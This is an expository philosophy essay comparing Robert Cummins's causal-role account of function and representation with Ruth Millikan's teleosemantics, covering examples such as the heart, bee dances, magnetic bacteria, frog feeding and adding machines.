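Cummins defines functions by a schema with five variables. Relative to an analytical account *A* of a system *s*'s capacity to *ψ*, the function of *x* in *s* is to *φ* if and only if both of these are true:

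- *x* is capable of *φ*-ing in *s*.
- *A* gives an appropriate and adequate explanation of how *s* can *ψ*, and does so partly by citing the capacity of *x* to *φ* in *s*.

Here *x* is a part of the system *s*, *φ* is something the part does, and *ψ* is something the whole system does. In the usual example, *x* is the heart, *φ* is pumping, *s* is the circulatory system, and *ψ* is carrying food, oxygen and waste around the body. The explanation *A* is the physiologist's account of how the body does this. Pumping is the heart's function relative to that explanation because the heart can pump and the explanation relies on that fact.

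When we say "the heart functions as a pump", we rarely add "relative to an explanation of circulation", because everyone takes that for granted. Cummins thinks this is why the statement sounds true without qualification.

Cummins has a variant for cases where one system does everything itself. Someone who knows nothing about cooking can bake a cake by following a recipe if each step is easy enough. In that case the steps have functions and the cook doesn't. Stirring may serve to keep the mixture from sticking to the pot at one point in the recipe and have a different function at another.

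The schema avoids the regress because it requires only that the circulatory system can do something, not that it has a function. A heart can therefore have a function even if the animal has none. The animal acquires a function only when somebody analyses a larger system it belongs to, such as a hive or an ecosystem.

### The heart as a noise-maker

Cummins's definition would be no better than the theories it replaces if it let any effect be a function. He tests it on a deliberately silly analysis. Each part of a mammal's circulatory system makes its own sound, and together these sounds make up a "circulatory noise". The heartbeat makes the noise throb, and because the heart can beat at various rates, the system can throb at various tempos. This is presumably all true, and it explains a capacity of the system by a capacity of the heart. Does the heart therefore have the function of making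 a throbbing noise?

Cummins replies that some analyses are much more worth having than others. He gives three measures of how interesting an analysis is:

- how much less sophisticated the parts' capacities are than the capacity they explain
- how different in type they are from that capacity
- how complex the organisation of the parts has to be

The last of these depends on the others, since a wider gap between the parts and the whole takes more organisation to close.

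The noise analysis does badly on all three criteria. It explains the system's throbbing by the heart's throbbing, which hardly differs from it in type or sophistication. The organisation also explains little, because the sounds simply combine. By contrast, a machine can solve logic problems although its parts do nothing more sophisticated than store ones and zeros, so the way they work together provides almost all of the explanation. A person and a machine might therefore solve a problem in much the same way despite being made of different materials. A bell and a synthesiser can also make similar sounds, but Cummins doesn't expect similar explanations, because we would learn nothing useful from a hypothesis about how the bell is organised.

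Cummins thinks talk of functions makes less sense as organisation matters less, but he doesn't claim to have drawn a line where it stops making sense. He admits that some will find this "philosophically disappointing". He also leaves open whether the heart could have the function of making noise. If heart sounds turned out to affect people's psychology, an analysis of that effect might well give the heart that function.

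The measures deal well with trivial analyses, but they can't exclude a sophisticated analysis of something harmful. In myasthenia gravis, for example, the immune system weakens the muscles by interfering with their receptors. A researcher could give an intricate account of how the body is able to do this, and the receptors would have a function relative to that account. Many critics have called the definition too permissive for such reasons. Christopher Boorse, a philosopher of medicine, accepts Cummins's style of analysis but counts only contributions to an organism's goals as functions.

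### Clouds and washing machines

The best-known example of this permissiveness is Millikan's case of the rain clouds, though she doesn't use it to refute Cummins. Clouds produce rain, which contributes to the water cycle's capacity to keep the soil moist enough for plants to grow. Yet clouds have no purpose and can't malfunction, and one that drifts over a field without raining has not gone wrong. Cummins's measures of interest wouldn't exclude the clouds, since producing rain differs in kind from keeping soil moist and the cycle has several stages. But he doesn't need to exclude them, because he never said that functions were purposes.

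Millikan's other example, in *Biofunctions*, is a washing machine. It cleans clothes, but it also warms the room and rattles the dishes in the cupboard. Nothing about the machine itself determines which of these capacities to explain, so the analyst has to choose one before starting the analysis.

Besides choosing to explain the clean clothes, we have to say what may go into the machine and what its surroundings may be like. The designers had in mind a current of about 110 volts, hot and cold water, and clothes with an ordinary amount of dirt on them, not clothes soaked in tar. Hot water poured from a bucket was an intended input for a machine of the 1920s, but it isn't for a modern one. The machine should also stand upright on a fairly level floor, in normal gravity, away from strong magnets. Suppose that someone fills it and turns it off, and the floor then happens to shake in a way that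 washes the clothes. Whether this counts as the system doing what we set out to explain depends on what conditions we allowed.

The manufacturer's circuit diagram seems to answer such questions, but only because it shows how the designers meant the machine to work, and Cummins's functions are not supposed to depend on anyone's design. Living things have no such diagram, and with them we also have to decide which changes are changes of state within the system and which are damage. Millikan isn't sure how far biologists can make these choices in a principled way, though she says she is more optimistic than she was in 1999.

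The analyst's interests determine which capacity of a system a Cummins function helps to explain, and under which inputs and conditions. Once these are specified, it is a matter of fact whether a part has the relevant capacity and whether that capacity helps to explain what the system does. But the same lump of matter can be many systems at once, so two scientists who give its parts different functions may both be right.

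### Can a part fail at its function?

Because Cummins's definition requires that *x* be capable of *φ*-ing, a diseased heart that can't pump isn't failing to perform a function. Cummins accepts this. He allows in a footnote that we might sometimes say a device has the function of preventing accidents although it can't prevent them, but only when we have its designers' intentions in mind. He thinks natural scientists don't appeal to intentions in their functional analyses.

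His followers have mostly agreed. Boorse says a can opener that can't open cans has only the *intended* function of opening them. Paul Davies argues that people who call an organ dysfunctional are projecting their own wishes and expectations onto it. These replies are consistent, but doctors who diagnose heart failure seem to be describing the patient rather than their own wishes or expectations.

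Conley (2023), in *Dispositionalism and Dysfunction*, argues that both sides conceded too much. A doctor can consistently say that a failing heart can't pump efficiently and that it can with medication or surgery, because a claim about what something is "capable" of is incomplete until the conditions are specified. If having a function requires a capacity under one set of conditions, and dysfunction requires only the absence of that capacity under another, a heart can have the function and still be dysfunctional.

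Conley develops the idea with the example of a rocket with an empty fuel tank. An engineer who plans to fill the tank in the morning might say that the rocket is capable of launching. If a villain ran for the launch button that night, the engineer could say with relief that it wasn't. When she is planning for the morning, she counts filling the tank among the things that set off the launch, but when the villain runs for the button, she counts the fuel as something the rocket must already have.

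The failing heart is similar. Suppose that a healthy heart pumps efficiently under conditions *T*, which include a supply of blood and electrical impulses to the muscle. The failing heart would pump efficiently under *T* if a further condition *C* also held, that its strength was back in the right proportion to the blood pressure. The patient's whole circulation would then become efficient too. The ordinary analysis of circulation thus explains what both people's bodies can do and shows why the patient's body needs *C*. Conley takes one version of the capacity as the standard, here pumping efficiently under *T* alone. A part is dysfunctional if it has the function but needs extra conditions to perform it, even if no doctor could bring those conditions about.

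This shows that Cummins's definition is compatible with malfunction, which nearly everyone had denied, but not which failures are malfunctions. An ostrich's wing is also capable of flight if we allow enough extra conditions, such as more muscle and different feathers, but nobody thinks ostriches have defective wings. Conley deliberately leaves open what makes one version of a capacity the standard, and mentions statistics, evolutionary history and designers' intentions as possibilities. The standard therefore has to come from outside the analysis.

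### Whether the standard has to come from history

Neander argued that physiologists can't do without such a standard. According to Garson's *How to be a function pluralist*, she reasoned that the bodies of a single species vary enormously and nobody could analyse each one separately, so physiologists describe a body, real or hypothetical, in which every part functions normally. She thinks the best way to define "normally", or at least a very good one, is that each part does what selection favoured it for. If so, physiologists rely on evolution even when they never mention it.

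She makes a good case that textbook physiology describes an ideal, as the washing machine's diagram does. Her inference from that ideal to selection is less secure, because the ideal might simply be what hearts typically do. Several defenders of Cummins have suggested something like this. On their view, a heart malfunctions if it can't make the contribution that other hearts generally make.

Garson, in *There Are No Ahistorical Theories of Function*, thinks this suggestion ends up relying on history. If every heart seized up at once, pumping would no longer be typical of hearts, so by this standard no heart would be malfunctioning, which is absurd. Mass dysfunction also happens in real life, as when ultraviolet radiation damaged frogs and toads on a large scale. Boorse faced the same objection and replied that what is typical of a species includes what was typical in the past, perhaps over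 millennia. Garson sees no better reply for Cummins's defenders, and that reply makes malfunction depend on history.

They might say instead that a part malfunctions when it can't do what we want. But Garson would prefer not to need sleep, and he points out that needing sleep isn't a dysfunction. They could add that we must also reasonably expect the part to do what we want. Garson replies that we can reasonably expect a hand to work in a certain way only because hands usually do, so this account again relies on statistics and the past. He allows that one theory of malfunction, Bence Nanay's, doesn't rely on history. It says that a part's function depends on what the part does in nearby possible worlds. Garson rejects it because it would make lactose intolerance a dysfunction in most Pacific Islanders, which biologists don't believe.

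In *Functions and History*, Conley (2025) replies that Garson's case misinterprets the theories it criticizes. For Boorse, a function is a contribution to a goal, and the past matters only to whether a function is a *normal* one. Cummins never set out to define malfunction, and a theory of functions can leave that task to another part of our account of science. Conley grants that history may be needed somewhere, but thinks it matters where. On this view, a thing's past affects what the thing does now only through the features it left behind. If having a function consisted in having a certain past, it would be hard to see how a function could help explain how a system works, which is what Cummins wanted functions for.

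Conley seems right about Cummins's definition, which mentions no history. Garson's argument is still a problem for anyone who wants to add a notion of malfunction to that definition without referring to the past. Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't establish Millikan's theory, because showing that hearts have long pumped doesn't show that they spread *because* they pumped. Garson recognises this, and proposes sorting theories by whether they treat a function as a cause of the trait's existence instead of by whether they mention history.

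### Using both notions

Many philosophers of biology have stopped looking for a single correct theory of function. These pluralists think biologists use the word in at least two senses, one close to Millikan's and one close to Cummins's. Garson contrasts two studies. When Tim Caro and colleagues asked about the function of zebra stripes, they wanted to know why zebras have them, so they collected historical data on where tsetse flies had lived. Kathleen Prudic and colleagues wanted only to show how the eyespots on butterfly wings help butterflies now, by drawing predators' attacks away from vital organs.

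Millikan accepts both notions, and for her the same effect can be a function of both kinds, as the heart's pumping is. In *Biofunctions*, she suggests that exaptations have Cummins functions in the life of the animal that are not proper functions. The palaeontologists Stephen Jay Gould and Elisabeth Vrba used this term for useful traits that evolved for some other purpose, or for none.

Some pluralists assign the two senses of "function" to different sciences. They think researchers who study animal behaviour usually mean selected effects, while neuroscientists and molecular biologists usually mean causal contributions. Garson disagrees, because natural selection is not the only kind of selection. An immune system selects among antibodies during an animal's lifetime, and learning by trial and error keeps some behaviours and drops others. An immunologist might therefore mean a selected effect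 without having evolution in mind. Garson recommends expecting both senses within any one science and using context to work out which one a biologist means.

The distinction has also mattered in biology. In 2012 the ENCODE consortium, which catalogues the working elements of human DNA, announced that more than 80 per cent of the human genome is functional. Many biologists had thought most of it was junk. Critics said that the consortium was using "function" far too loosely or confusing the two senses, and its scientists later replied that molecular biology needs both. Even Cummins's definition does not give a function to every stretch of DNA that does something in the cell. What the DNA does must help to explain something that the cell, or some larger system, can do.

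## How Millikan derives meaning from use

A heart has a proper function, but it isn't about anything. To explain how some things with functions also come to have content, Millikan looks at cases where one device, the producer, makes a signal and another, the consumer, uses it. A representation is what passes between them, and evolution or learning must have fitted the producer and consumer to work together.

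The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses beavers to illustrate the producer and consumer of a signal. A beaver that senses danger slaps its tail on the water, and nearby beavers dive for cover. The beaver that makes the splash is the producer, and those that dive are consumers. The producer and consumer can also be inside one animal. A frog's visual system produces a nerve signal when something small and dark moves past, and the mechanism that shoots out the tongue consumes it.

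### The consumer rule

Millikan works out what a signal means by looking at past occasions when consumers did their job by responding to signals of that kind, and so helped to keep their own kind going. She then looks for the most direct Normal explanation of those successes, which is the least detailed one that still covers most of them. This explanation has to mention a condition that matches the signal, and that condition is the signal's content. For example, diving in response to a splash helped beavers in the past when there was danger near the splash, so a splash means that there is danger here now.

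In *Teleosemantics*, Papineau applies the same idea to the vervet monkeys of Kenya, which have different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. Monkeys run into the trees when they hear the leopard call, look up at the eagle call and look down at the snake call. For Papineau, the truth condition of each call is the circumstance in which the monkeys' response to it would help them survive.

Millikan's rule is about how consumers have usually succeeded, so it requires only that the truth of beliefs be part of the explanation of how beliefs have generally done their job. Kingsbury compares it with simpler rules that don't work. On one of these, the content of a belief is whatever has to be so for the belief to help satisfy a desire. But someone who wrongly believes that it will rain may take an umbrella, and her belief then helps to keep her dry when a water pipe bursts, although there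 is no rain. On another, the content is whatever guarantees success. But a person tied to a railway track may have nothing but true beliefs and still be run over.

In *A Bet With Peacocke*, Millikan says that the producer also influences content, though many readers have thought otherwise because her rule begins with the consumer. The producer's function must be to make signals that match the world in the way the consumer needs. Functions come from what ancestors did, so earlier producers must have had some systematic way of achieving this match, at least under some conditions, though they need not have achieved it often. This requirement is much weaker than Dretske's indication, in which a state guarantees that the condition it indicates holds.

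### Working out the bee's dance

Karl von Frisch decoded the honeybee's dance in the 1920s, according to an account published by Pioneer Works, an arts and science centre in New York. A bee that has found nectar returns to the dark hive and dances on its vertical surface, shaking her abdomen from side to side. The angle between her dance and the vertical matches the angle between the directions of the nectar and the sun. Another feature of the dance gives the distance.

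Shea (2013), in *Millikan's Isomorphism Requirement*, sets out the rule with invented distances. One waggle goes with nectar 300 metres away, two with 150 metres, three with 100, four with 75 and five with 60. If *θ* is the angle of the dance to the vertical and *n* is the number of waggles, then:

- the nectar is in the direction *θ* degrees from the sun
- its distance from the hive is 300/*n* metres.

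A dance at 84 degrees with three waggles therefore means that there is nectar 100 metres away, 84 degrees from the direction of the sun. (Real bees use a longer waggle run for a longer distance, so Shea's invented rule goes the wrong way, but this makes no difference to the argument.)

Millikan requires every representation to belong to a system like this, in which changes to the signal correspond to changes in what it represents. If a bee turns her dance ten degrees further from the vertical, the place it represents is ten degrees further from the direction of the sun. Let *M* be the rule that takes each dance to a place, *f* the operation of turning a dance by ten degrees, and *g* the operation of turning a direction by ten degrees. Then for any dance *x*,

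*M*(*f*(*x*)) = *g*(*M*(*x*)).

Turning the bee's dance and then finding the place it indicates gives the same result as finding the place first and then turning the direction. A one-to-one correspondence that preserves structure in this way is an isomorphism. The beaver's splash belongs to a simpler system of the same kind, in which a splash at a different time or place means danger at that time or place.

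Shea doubts that the isomorphism explains anything. Suppose that bees had flown 75 metres for one waggle, 300 for two, 60 for three, 150 for four and 100 for five, and that dancers had matched their waggles to nectar at those distances. By Millikan's rule, those distances would have been the contents, although no simple formula connects them to the number of waggles. The history of use determines which of the countless possible correspondences is right, and any theory that gives each signal a content will produce some correspondence.

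Millikan sometimes writes as if picturing the world were the basic relation and functions were needed only to account for error. Shea thinks functions are more basic, and his example seems to support him. His reading also defends Millikan against critics such as Peter Godfrey-Smith, who object that isomorphisms are too easy to find. Cummins faces a related difficulty over alternative interpretations. On Shea's reading, a neat correspondence isn't enough for content, whether it involves bees or word embeddings, the lists of numbers language models use to encode words.

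A systematic rule does have one advantage over an arbitrary list, because it can give meaning to signals that have never been used. Six waggles would mean 50 metres by the formula even if no bee had ever made six, but the list gives no distance for six.

### True and false dances

Suppose a bee dances at 84 degrees with three waggles, which under the rule indicates a place 100 metres away in that direction, but there is no nectar there. Following dances helped earlier bees because there was nectar where the rule put it. So this dance means that there is nectar at the place it indicates, and the dance is false.

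Bees that follow a false dance may still find nectar. Millikan imagines that some happens to lie along their route, that a strong wind blows them off course to it, or that the owner of a bee trap is waiting to carry them to a good site. The dance is still false in these cases because none of these accidents is part of the explanation that covers most past successes. This would be so even if a few of the bees' ancestors had been lucky in the same ways. A signal can also be true by accident. Mann and Pain (2021), in *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*, point out that a signal's truth depends only on whether it matches the world, not on how it came about on that occasion. If a bee dances wrongly but there happens to be nectar at the place her dance picks out, the dance is true.

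Besides nectar, earlier bees needed mild weather, clean air, a sun that wasn't eclipsed, and no bee-eating birds on the way. Why doesn't the dance also mean that there are no predators?

The basic factors in an explanation differ from the background conditions. For small swings, a pendulum of length *L* takes a time *T* = 2π√(*L*/*g*) to swing out and back, where *g* is the strength of gravity. A pendulum about a metre long takes two seconds, and one four times as long takes four seconds. Their lengths explain the difference. Neither would keep time if somebody kept bumping it, but the absence of bumps is a background condition. It has to hold for every pendulum, whatever its length, so it can't explain why one swings more slowly than another.

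The position of the nectar is like the length of the pendulum, because different positions go with different dances and different flights. The absence of bee-eaters is like the absence of bumps. But the comparison doesn't settle what the dance represents, because what we treat as background can depend on what we want to explain. Someone comparing clocks on the Earth and the Moon would treat gravity as a basic factor. Millikan's answer depends less on our interests. Dancers can't systematically vary their dances with the location of bee-eaters, and watching bees can't use such variation, so the dance doesn't represent bee-eaters or their absence.

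### Magnetic bacteria

Some marine bacteria need to avoid oxygen. They contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north, which takes them down into sediment with little oxygen. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them up into water with enough oxygen to kill them.

Dretske hoped this would be a simple natural case of misrepresentation, but he saw that it depends on what the magnets' function is. They are misrepresenting if their function is to indicate where there is little oxygen, but working perfectly if it is to indicate the local magnetic field. Selection seems to have favoured both, since the bacteria reached low oxygen by following the field. In 1986 Dretske concluded that only a creature able to learn any number of new ways of detecting a thing can definitely represent that thing. This seems too strict, because it leaves out whatever animals can perceive from birth.

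Millikan's rule requires no learning. In the bacterium, the consumer is whatever moves it in the direction of the magnetic pull. Moving that way kept earlier bacteria alive because the water there had little oxygen, not because the magnetic field itself did them any good. The pull therefore means that low-oxygen water lies in that direction, which is false near a bar magnet. The same reasoning explains why someone looking at a chair sees the chair and not the light reflected from it. People use what they see to act on the chair, for example by sitting on it, and not to act on the light.

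The bacterium is nevertheless a borderline case of representation. Its magnets turn the whole cell like a compass needle, so it is hard to distinguish the producer from the consumer.

### Describing and directing at once

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe observed that the same list of groceries can be a shopping list or an inventory. If the list doesn't match what is in the bag, the mistake is in the bag when the list is a shopping list, and in the list when it is an inventory. Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, calls representations like the shopping list directive and those like the inventory descriptive. A directive representation has the function of guiding its consumers to bring about what it represents. The content of a descriptive representation is a condition that must hold for its consumers to do their jobs in the Normal way by relying on it.

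Some representations are both descriptive and directive. Millikan names them after the pushmi-pullyu, an animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories that faces both ways. When a hen finds food, she calls her chicks, and the call's function is to bring them to the food. Its directive content is roughly "come here and eat". The call can perform this function in the Normal way only if the hen has found food, so its descriptive content is "there is food here now". The bee's dance is another example, since it describes where the nectar is and directs other bees to fly there.

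The call probably makes chicks run without their first having to combine a belief that there is food over there with a desire to eat. Millikan therefore thinks that pushmi-pullyu representations are more primitive than beliefs or desires, and not just a combination of the two. The belief that there is an umbrella in the hall closet isn't tied to any particular action. It might help someone to stay dry, or to work out whether Susan has returned the umbrella, but it is useless without a goal, just as a desire is useless without some information about how to satisfy it. An animal therefore benefits from having separate beliefs and desires only if it can combine them by inference. Once it can, it can store facts that it has no use for yet, and want things that it doesn't yet know how to get.

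Bees may be more sophisticated than this suggests. Millikan cites evidence that a bee marks the position of the nectar on an inner map, and that it ignores a dance pointing to where it has learned there is a large body of water. She would still count the mark on the map as a pushmi-pullyu representation if the bee only ever uses it to fly to the nectar and collect it. But a bee that checks a dance against what it already knows comes a little closer to having a belief.

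Millikan also finds representations of this kind in human life. A parent who tells a child "we don't eat peas with our fingers" both describes what people do and tells the child what to do. An intention may also do both, directing an action and describing the future so that the person can plan around it.

### Thoughts that nobody has had before

Kingsbury supposes that she is the first person ever to believe there is play-dough stuck to her computer mouse, so no earlier belief of that type has helped anyone. Her belief can still have a derived proper function, as a chameleon's new skin pattern does, because the mechanisms that produced it have the function of producing beliefs that match the world. But this doesn't yet explain why her belief has to match play-dough on a mouse in particular.

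The mapping rule explains how a new representation can have content. A bee dance at exactly 84 degrees with three waggles would have content even if no bee had ever danced at that angle, or had never combined it with three waggles, because the rule that explains the success of earlier dances applies to it too. Beliefs also form a system. The belief about the play-dough is related to other beliefs about play-dough, about computer mice, and about one thing being stuck to another. According to Kingsbury, these relations match relations among the corresponding states of affairs, so the rule gives the new belief its content.

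The step from bees to people is less secure. Shea points out that each part of a dance has its own truth condition, since three waggles mean nectar 100 metres away whatever the direction. But the words "is tall" are neither true nor false without a subject, and Shea finds it unclear how separate relational functions would apply to parts like this. Millikan admits that we know little about how people normally acquire concepts. So for human beliefs, she has mostly described the form an explanation would take rather than given one.

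The philosopher Christopher Peacocke raised a different difficulty, about beliefs whose truth depends partly on things that can never affect the believer. Some stars may be too far away to affect us. If someone has a belief about all stars, why isn't its content limited to the stars that could affect her? Millikan replies that beliefs about "all" things of some kind got their mapping rule from everyday cases in which every one of the things mattered, such as the belief that all the cookies have been eaten.

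A rule limited to things that can affect the believer would fit the cookies just as well, so the cookie example isn't enough to reject Peacocke's alternative. But Millikan also asks how the mechanisms that form beliefs could vary them according to which facts will later affect the believer, and they seem to have no systematic way to do this. That is a good reason to reject the alternative, though it still depends on the simplest rule that covers the past cases being the right one for the stars.

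### Fly, food or small dark thing?

A frog snaps at flies and at other small, dark, moving things. Philosophers have disagreed for decades about whether its nerve signal represents a fly, food, or a small, dark, moving thing. The frog's ordinary behaviour doesn't settle the question, because where frogs live, something that fits one of these descriptions usually fits all three.

For Millikan, the frog's signal means "frog food". The tongue mechanism's function is to feed the frog, and in the past it did this when the thing it caught was nourishing. Neither the thing's colour nor its being a fly did the frog any good. If an experimenter flicks a pellet past the frog, the signal is false because the pellet is not food.

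Karen Neander looks to the producer of the signal instead. For her, the content of a perceptual signal depends on what the visual system has the function of detecting, and the frog's visual system detects small, dark, moving things. On this view, the frog sees the pellet correctly and then swallows something bad for it. Her answer has the advantage of fitting how neuroscientists describe what animals' nervous systems pick out.

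Paul Pietroski's story of the kimu also supports an answer like Neander's. The kimu are colour-blind creatures until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that occurs in response to red. Those kimu enjoy the state, so every morning they climb a hill to see the rising sun or red flowers. Predators called snorf hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads only because the climbers escape them. Pietroski thinks the brain state represents red. By Millikan's rule it would represent the absence of snorf, which is strange if the kimu know nothing about snorf. The story is less persuasive if we imagine that the kimu are as simple as frogs, because then we have little idea what their states ought to represent.

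Martínez argues in *Teleosemantics and Indeterminacy* that producer-based and consumer-based theories have opposite forms of the same problem. With producer-based theories, it is hard to explain why the frog's signal means a small dark thing in the world and not something closer to the frog, such as a shadow on its retina. It is also unclear how Neander's approach would extend to human beliefs. With consumer-based theories, it is hard to keep the content from becoming too specific. Food did not benefit earlier frogs if it was infected or if a crow was standing nearby, so perhaps the signal means uninfected food with no crow nearby.

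In a similar example from Neander, a male hoverfly chases a passing female when a shadow of a certain shape and speed crosses his retina. Earlier males had offspring only if the female they chased was fertile and survived long enough to reproduce. Millikan replies that the male's visual system can't have the function of representing fertility, because it isn't sensitive to any sign that a female is fertile.

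Martínez answers that a signal can carry information about fertility even though the male hoverfly can't tell fertile females from infertile ones. Suppose that of every 100 things that fly past him, 20 are female hoverflies and 16 of those are fertile. His detector responds to all 20 females and to 10 of the other things. The chance that a passing thing is a fertile female is 16 in 100 before the detector responds and 16 in 30 afterwards.

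Millikan has a stricter test. If we already know that the passing thing is a female hoverfly, the detector's response doesn't change the chance that she is fertile, which is 16 in 20 either way. Martínez sees no good reason to begin with females, because if we begin with all hoverflies, the response does make a fertile female more likely. Also, if we already know that a shadow of the right shape and speed has crossed the retina, the response doesn't change the chance that a female cast it. So by Millikan's test the signal wouldn't represent females either, but only the shadow, which is the sort of content she wanted to avoid.

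Shea has proposed a hybrid theory elsewhere, on which the content of a simple signal must explain the consumer's success and the signal must also carry information about that content. He thinks content can't properly explain success without the information requirement. If the content is just whatever success needed, then explaining a frog's success by the truth of its signal comes close to saying that the frog succeeded because the conditions for success were met. His theory can agree with Millikan's answer, because the frog's signal does carry information about food, and food explains why frogs survived. The two views are fairly close, since Millikan already requires a producer that can make the signal match the world. But if Martínez is right that signals carry information so easily, the information requirement won't rule out uninfected food as the content.

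Martínez thinks the trouble arises because selection depends only on a mechanism's total benefit, which we can describe in several ways. He imagines a creature called Democritus, whose brain has a mechanism that switches on near anything orange and round and makes him eat it. Most such things where he lives are peaches. To calculate the benefit of a peach detector, Martínez would sort the occasions into hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections, multiply the chance of each by its effect on survival, and add the results.

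Suppose that Democritus eats ten orange round things, nine peaches and one ball. Each peach benefits him by 5 units and the ball harms him by 1, so the net benefit is 44. If the mechanism is a peach detector, it had nine hits worth 5 each and one false alarm worth −1. If it is a detector of orange round things, it had ten hits worth an average of 4.4. The total is the same under either description, so selection would favour the mechanism equally.

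Martínez says that the signal's content is *peach*, the natural kind, rather than either the property that the creature can detect or the property that does it good. Being orange and round goes with being nourishing in that place because peaches produce more peaches, and the content is the kind that this process holds together. A cardboard orange would then cause a false signal, as it should. The proposal works well for a creature with one kind of food, but its implications for the frog are less clear, because the small, dark, edible things that frogs eat come from many species that reproduce separately.

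We should probably not expect an exact answer for a frog. Martínez himself says our intuitions about such simple states rule out some contents but don't identify a single one. The problem is more serious for human beliefs, because a person can clearly believe that something is a fly without believing that it is food.

### Beliefs that are useful though false

Some false beliefs seem to do people good. Kingsbury discusses evidence that people who slightly overrate their abilities tend to be happier and cope better with stress. If selection favoured this tendency, the beliefs would serve their function whether or not they were true, and it might seem that we couldn't use that function to find their content.

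One reply is that such beliefs may only make people feel good, and that nobody is using them as representations when they have this effect. Kingsbury thinks this reply won't work for her other example. Women who have given birth are said to remember the pain as less severe than it was, and this may make them more willing to have another child. Here the false belief influences a decision, as beliefs normally do.

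Millikan answers that a belief's content depends on its place in a whole system, and that the mapping rule comes from what has made that system successful. The belief that childbirth isn't very painful is related to other beliefs about childbirth and pain, most of which have helped people by being true. It also encourages women to have children however painful childbirth actually is, so the pain itself isn't a Normal condition for its success. Her theory would be in trouble if a mechanism produced beliefs *because* they were false and didn't rely on other mechanisms that produce true ones, but neither example involves such a mechanism. A false belief about pain can encourage someone only because it is about pain, and the useful true beliefs explain why it has that subject.

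### Is this more than responsiveness?

Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin accept much of this account of how the frog works, but deny that the frog's signal has any content. They think selection can produce states that respond reliably to the surroundings and guide behaviour, but that this isn't enough for a state to represent things as being a certain way. In their view, content depends on human social practices. Mann and Pain offer the everyday comparison of a car whose headlights come on automatically when it gets dark. Hutto and Myin would accept that something in the car tracks the light and can go wrong, but not that it is true or false.

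Mann and Pain think this objection applies to some theories of content but not to Millikan's. Some philosophers start with natural correlations, such as the one between smoke and fire, and add that a representation has the function of correlating with something. Smoke without a fire is not a mistake, and it may seem doubtful that adding a function could make it one. Millikan starts instead with the match between a bee's dance and the nectar, which the dance has the function of achieving because dancers and watchers evolved together. A dance can therefore fail to match the nectar, and this failure explains why the bees come back without any. Mann and Pain say that critics who deny that this is falsehood should say what is missing, and that few do.

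John Haugeland imagined birds living among butterflies, some of which are poisonous. Most of the poisonous ones are yellow, and the birds have evolved to avoid yellow butterflies. They also avoid an edible butterfly with an unusual pattern of red and green stripes, because their colour detectors can't tell it from a yellow one. Haugeland argued that we can't call this a mistake, since every normal bird of the species does it, and biology gives us no standard by which a whole species is wrong. Mann and Pain reply that the further standard he wanted might itself depend on functions. Millikan's rule also suggests a more direct answer. Avoiding butterflies helped earlier birds when the butterflies were poisonous, so the detectors' signal means something like "poisonous". The signal is false when the butterfly is the edible striped one, even if every bird in the species makes the same mistake.

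Mann and Pain worry that the rest of the disagreement may be about words, because both sides can describe the same mechanisms in the frog and the same ways they fail. But Hutto and Myin also think that a state with content must represent its object in a particular way. Suppose Fred doesn't know that Mark Twain is his neighbour Sam Clemens. He reads that Mark Twain has died and isn't much affected. Later he hears that Sam Clemens has died, and is upset. His two beliefs are true under the same conditions, so a theory that explains only truth conditions may seem unable to explain why he reacts differently.

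Mann and Pain answer that the beliefs can differ without having different contents. Millikan holds that people recognise the same thing again using mental structures she calls unicepts. Fred has two unicepts for one man, one connected with the name "Twain" and with *Huckleberry Finn*, and the other with the neighbour he used to meet in the street. The second belief upsets him because only it involves the unicept connected with his neighbour. This explanation is compatible with the consumer rule but doesn't follow from it.

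## How Cummins derives representation from interpretation

Cummins bases his 1989 theory of representation on the adding machine. We understand how such a machine adds, and part of the explanation is that its displays represent numbers. According to the computational theory of cognition, thinking is the same sort of process on a larger scale. If that is right, the symbols in a mind should represent things the way the machine's displays represent numbers.

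This starting point leads Cummins to disagree with Millikan. Computational theorists appeal to representations to explain how a creature succeeds, while she appeals to the success of its ancestors to explain what its representations mean. In *Interpretational Semantics*, Cummins says that her approach appears to reverse the order of explanation. He also thinks that, for a computational theorist, what a system represents should depend on its formal structure, which two systems with different histories could share.

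### How a machine adds

An adding machine turns sequences of key presses into displays. If someone presses clear, 2, plus, 3 and equals, for example, it displays "5". Let *g* be the function from these sequences to displays. Cummins says that the machine *satisfies* *g*, because its key presses and displays are literally the inputs and outputs of *g*. In the same way, a mousetrap satisfies a function from being tripped to snapping shut. But no machine can satisfy addition, because addition takes pairs of numbers to numbers, and numbers are not physical things that a machine can act on. A machine can only *instantiate* addition, by satisfying a function whose inputs and outputs represent numbers.

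To say which numbers they represent, we need an interpretation, *I*, which assigns a pair of numbers to each sequence of key presses and a number to each display. The machine instantiates addition if there is an interpretation such that

*g*(*x*) = *y* if and only if +(*I*(*x*)) = *I*(*y*).

If *x* is the sequence of key presses above and *y* is the display "5", the left side means that those key presses produce that display. *I*(*x*) is the pair (2, 3) and *I*(*y*) is 5, so the right side means that 2 + 3 = 5. The two sides match for every sum an adding machine can handle. Cummins compares this to Tower Bridge in London, where two towers connect the road to a walkway high above it. The road is the physical process, the walkway is addition, and the towers are the interpretation.

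The machine satisfies *g* by running a program that divides *g* into simpler steps, each of which some part of the machine can satisfy directly. The result of each step sets off the next, so nothing else has to keep the steps in order. This applies the analytical strategy of Cummins's 1975 paper to a computer.

Cummins thinks the displays represent numbers because the machine adds. It also seems natural to say the reverse, that the machine adds because its displays represent numbers, and Cummins sees some truth in this but thinks it less important. Suppose someone crossed the wires, so that the display shows "8" for every sum of five and "5" for every sum of eight. Although "8" still means eight to us, in this machine it means five, because that is the interpretation under which the machine adds. We couldn't describe the display as scrambled unless its states had meanings in the machine independent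 of what numerals usually mean.

Cummins also imagines archaeologists who know from documents that a device is an adding machine but can't tell how to enter numbers or read the results. When they find an interpretation under which the device adds, they have found out what its states represent, and he thinks there is no further fact to discover.

### Representation as simulation

Cummins calls this kind of representation *s-representation*, where "s" stands for simulation. A system's states s-represent the things an interpretation assigns to them if, under that interpretation, the system simulates a process involving those things. An equation represents the path of a cannonball in this sense.

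Galileo's figures work in the same way. A horizontal line stands for time and a vertical line for speed. A body that moves at a steady 10 metres per second for 4 seconds travels 40 metres, which is the area of a rectangle with those sides. A body that speeds up evenly from rest to 10 metres per second over the same time travels 20 metres, the area of a triangle with the same base and height. The areas are related to each other as the distances are, so someone can learn about motion by doing geometry.

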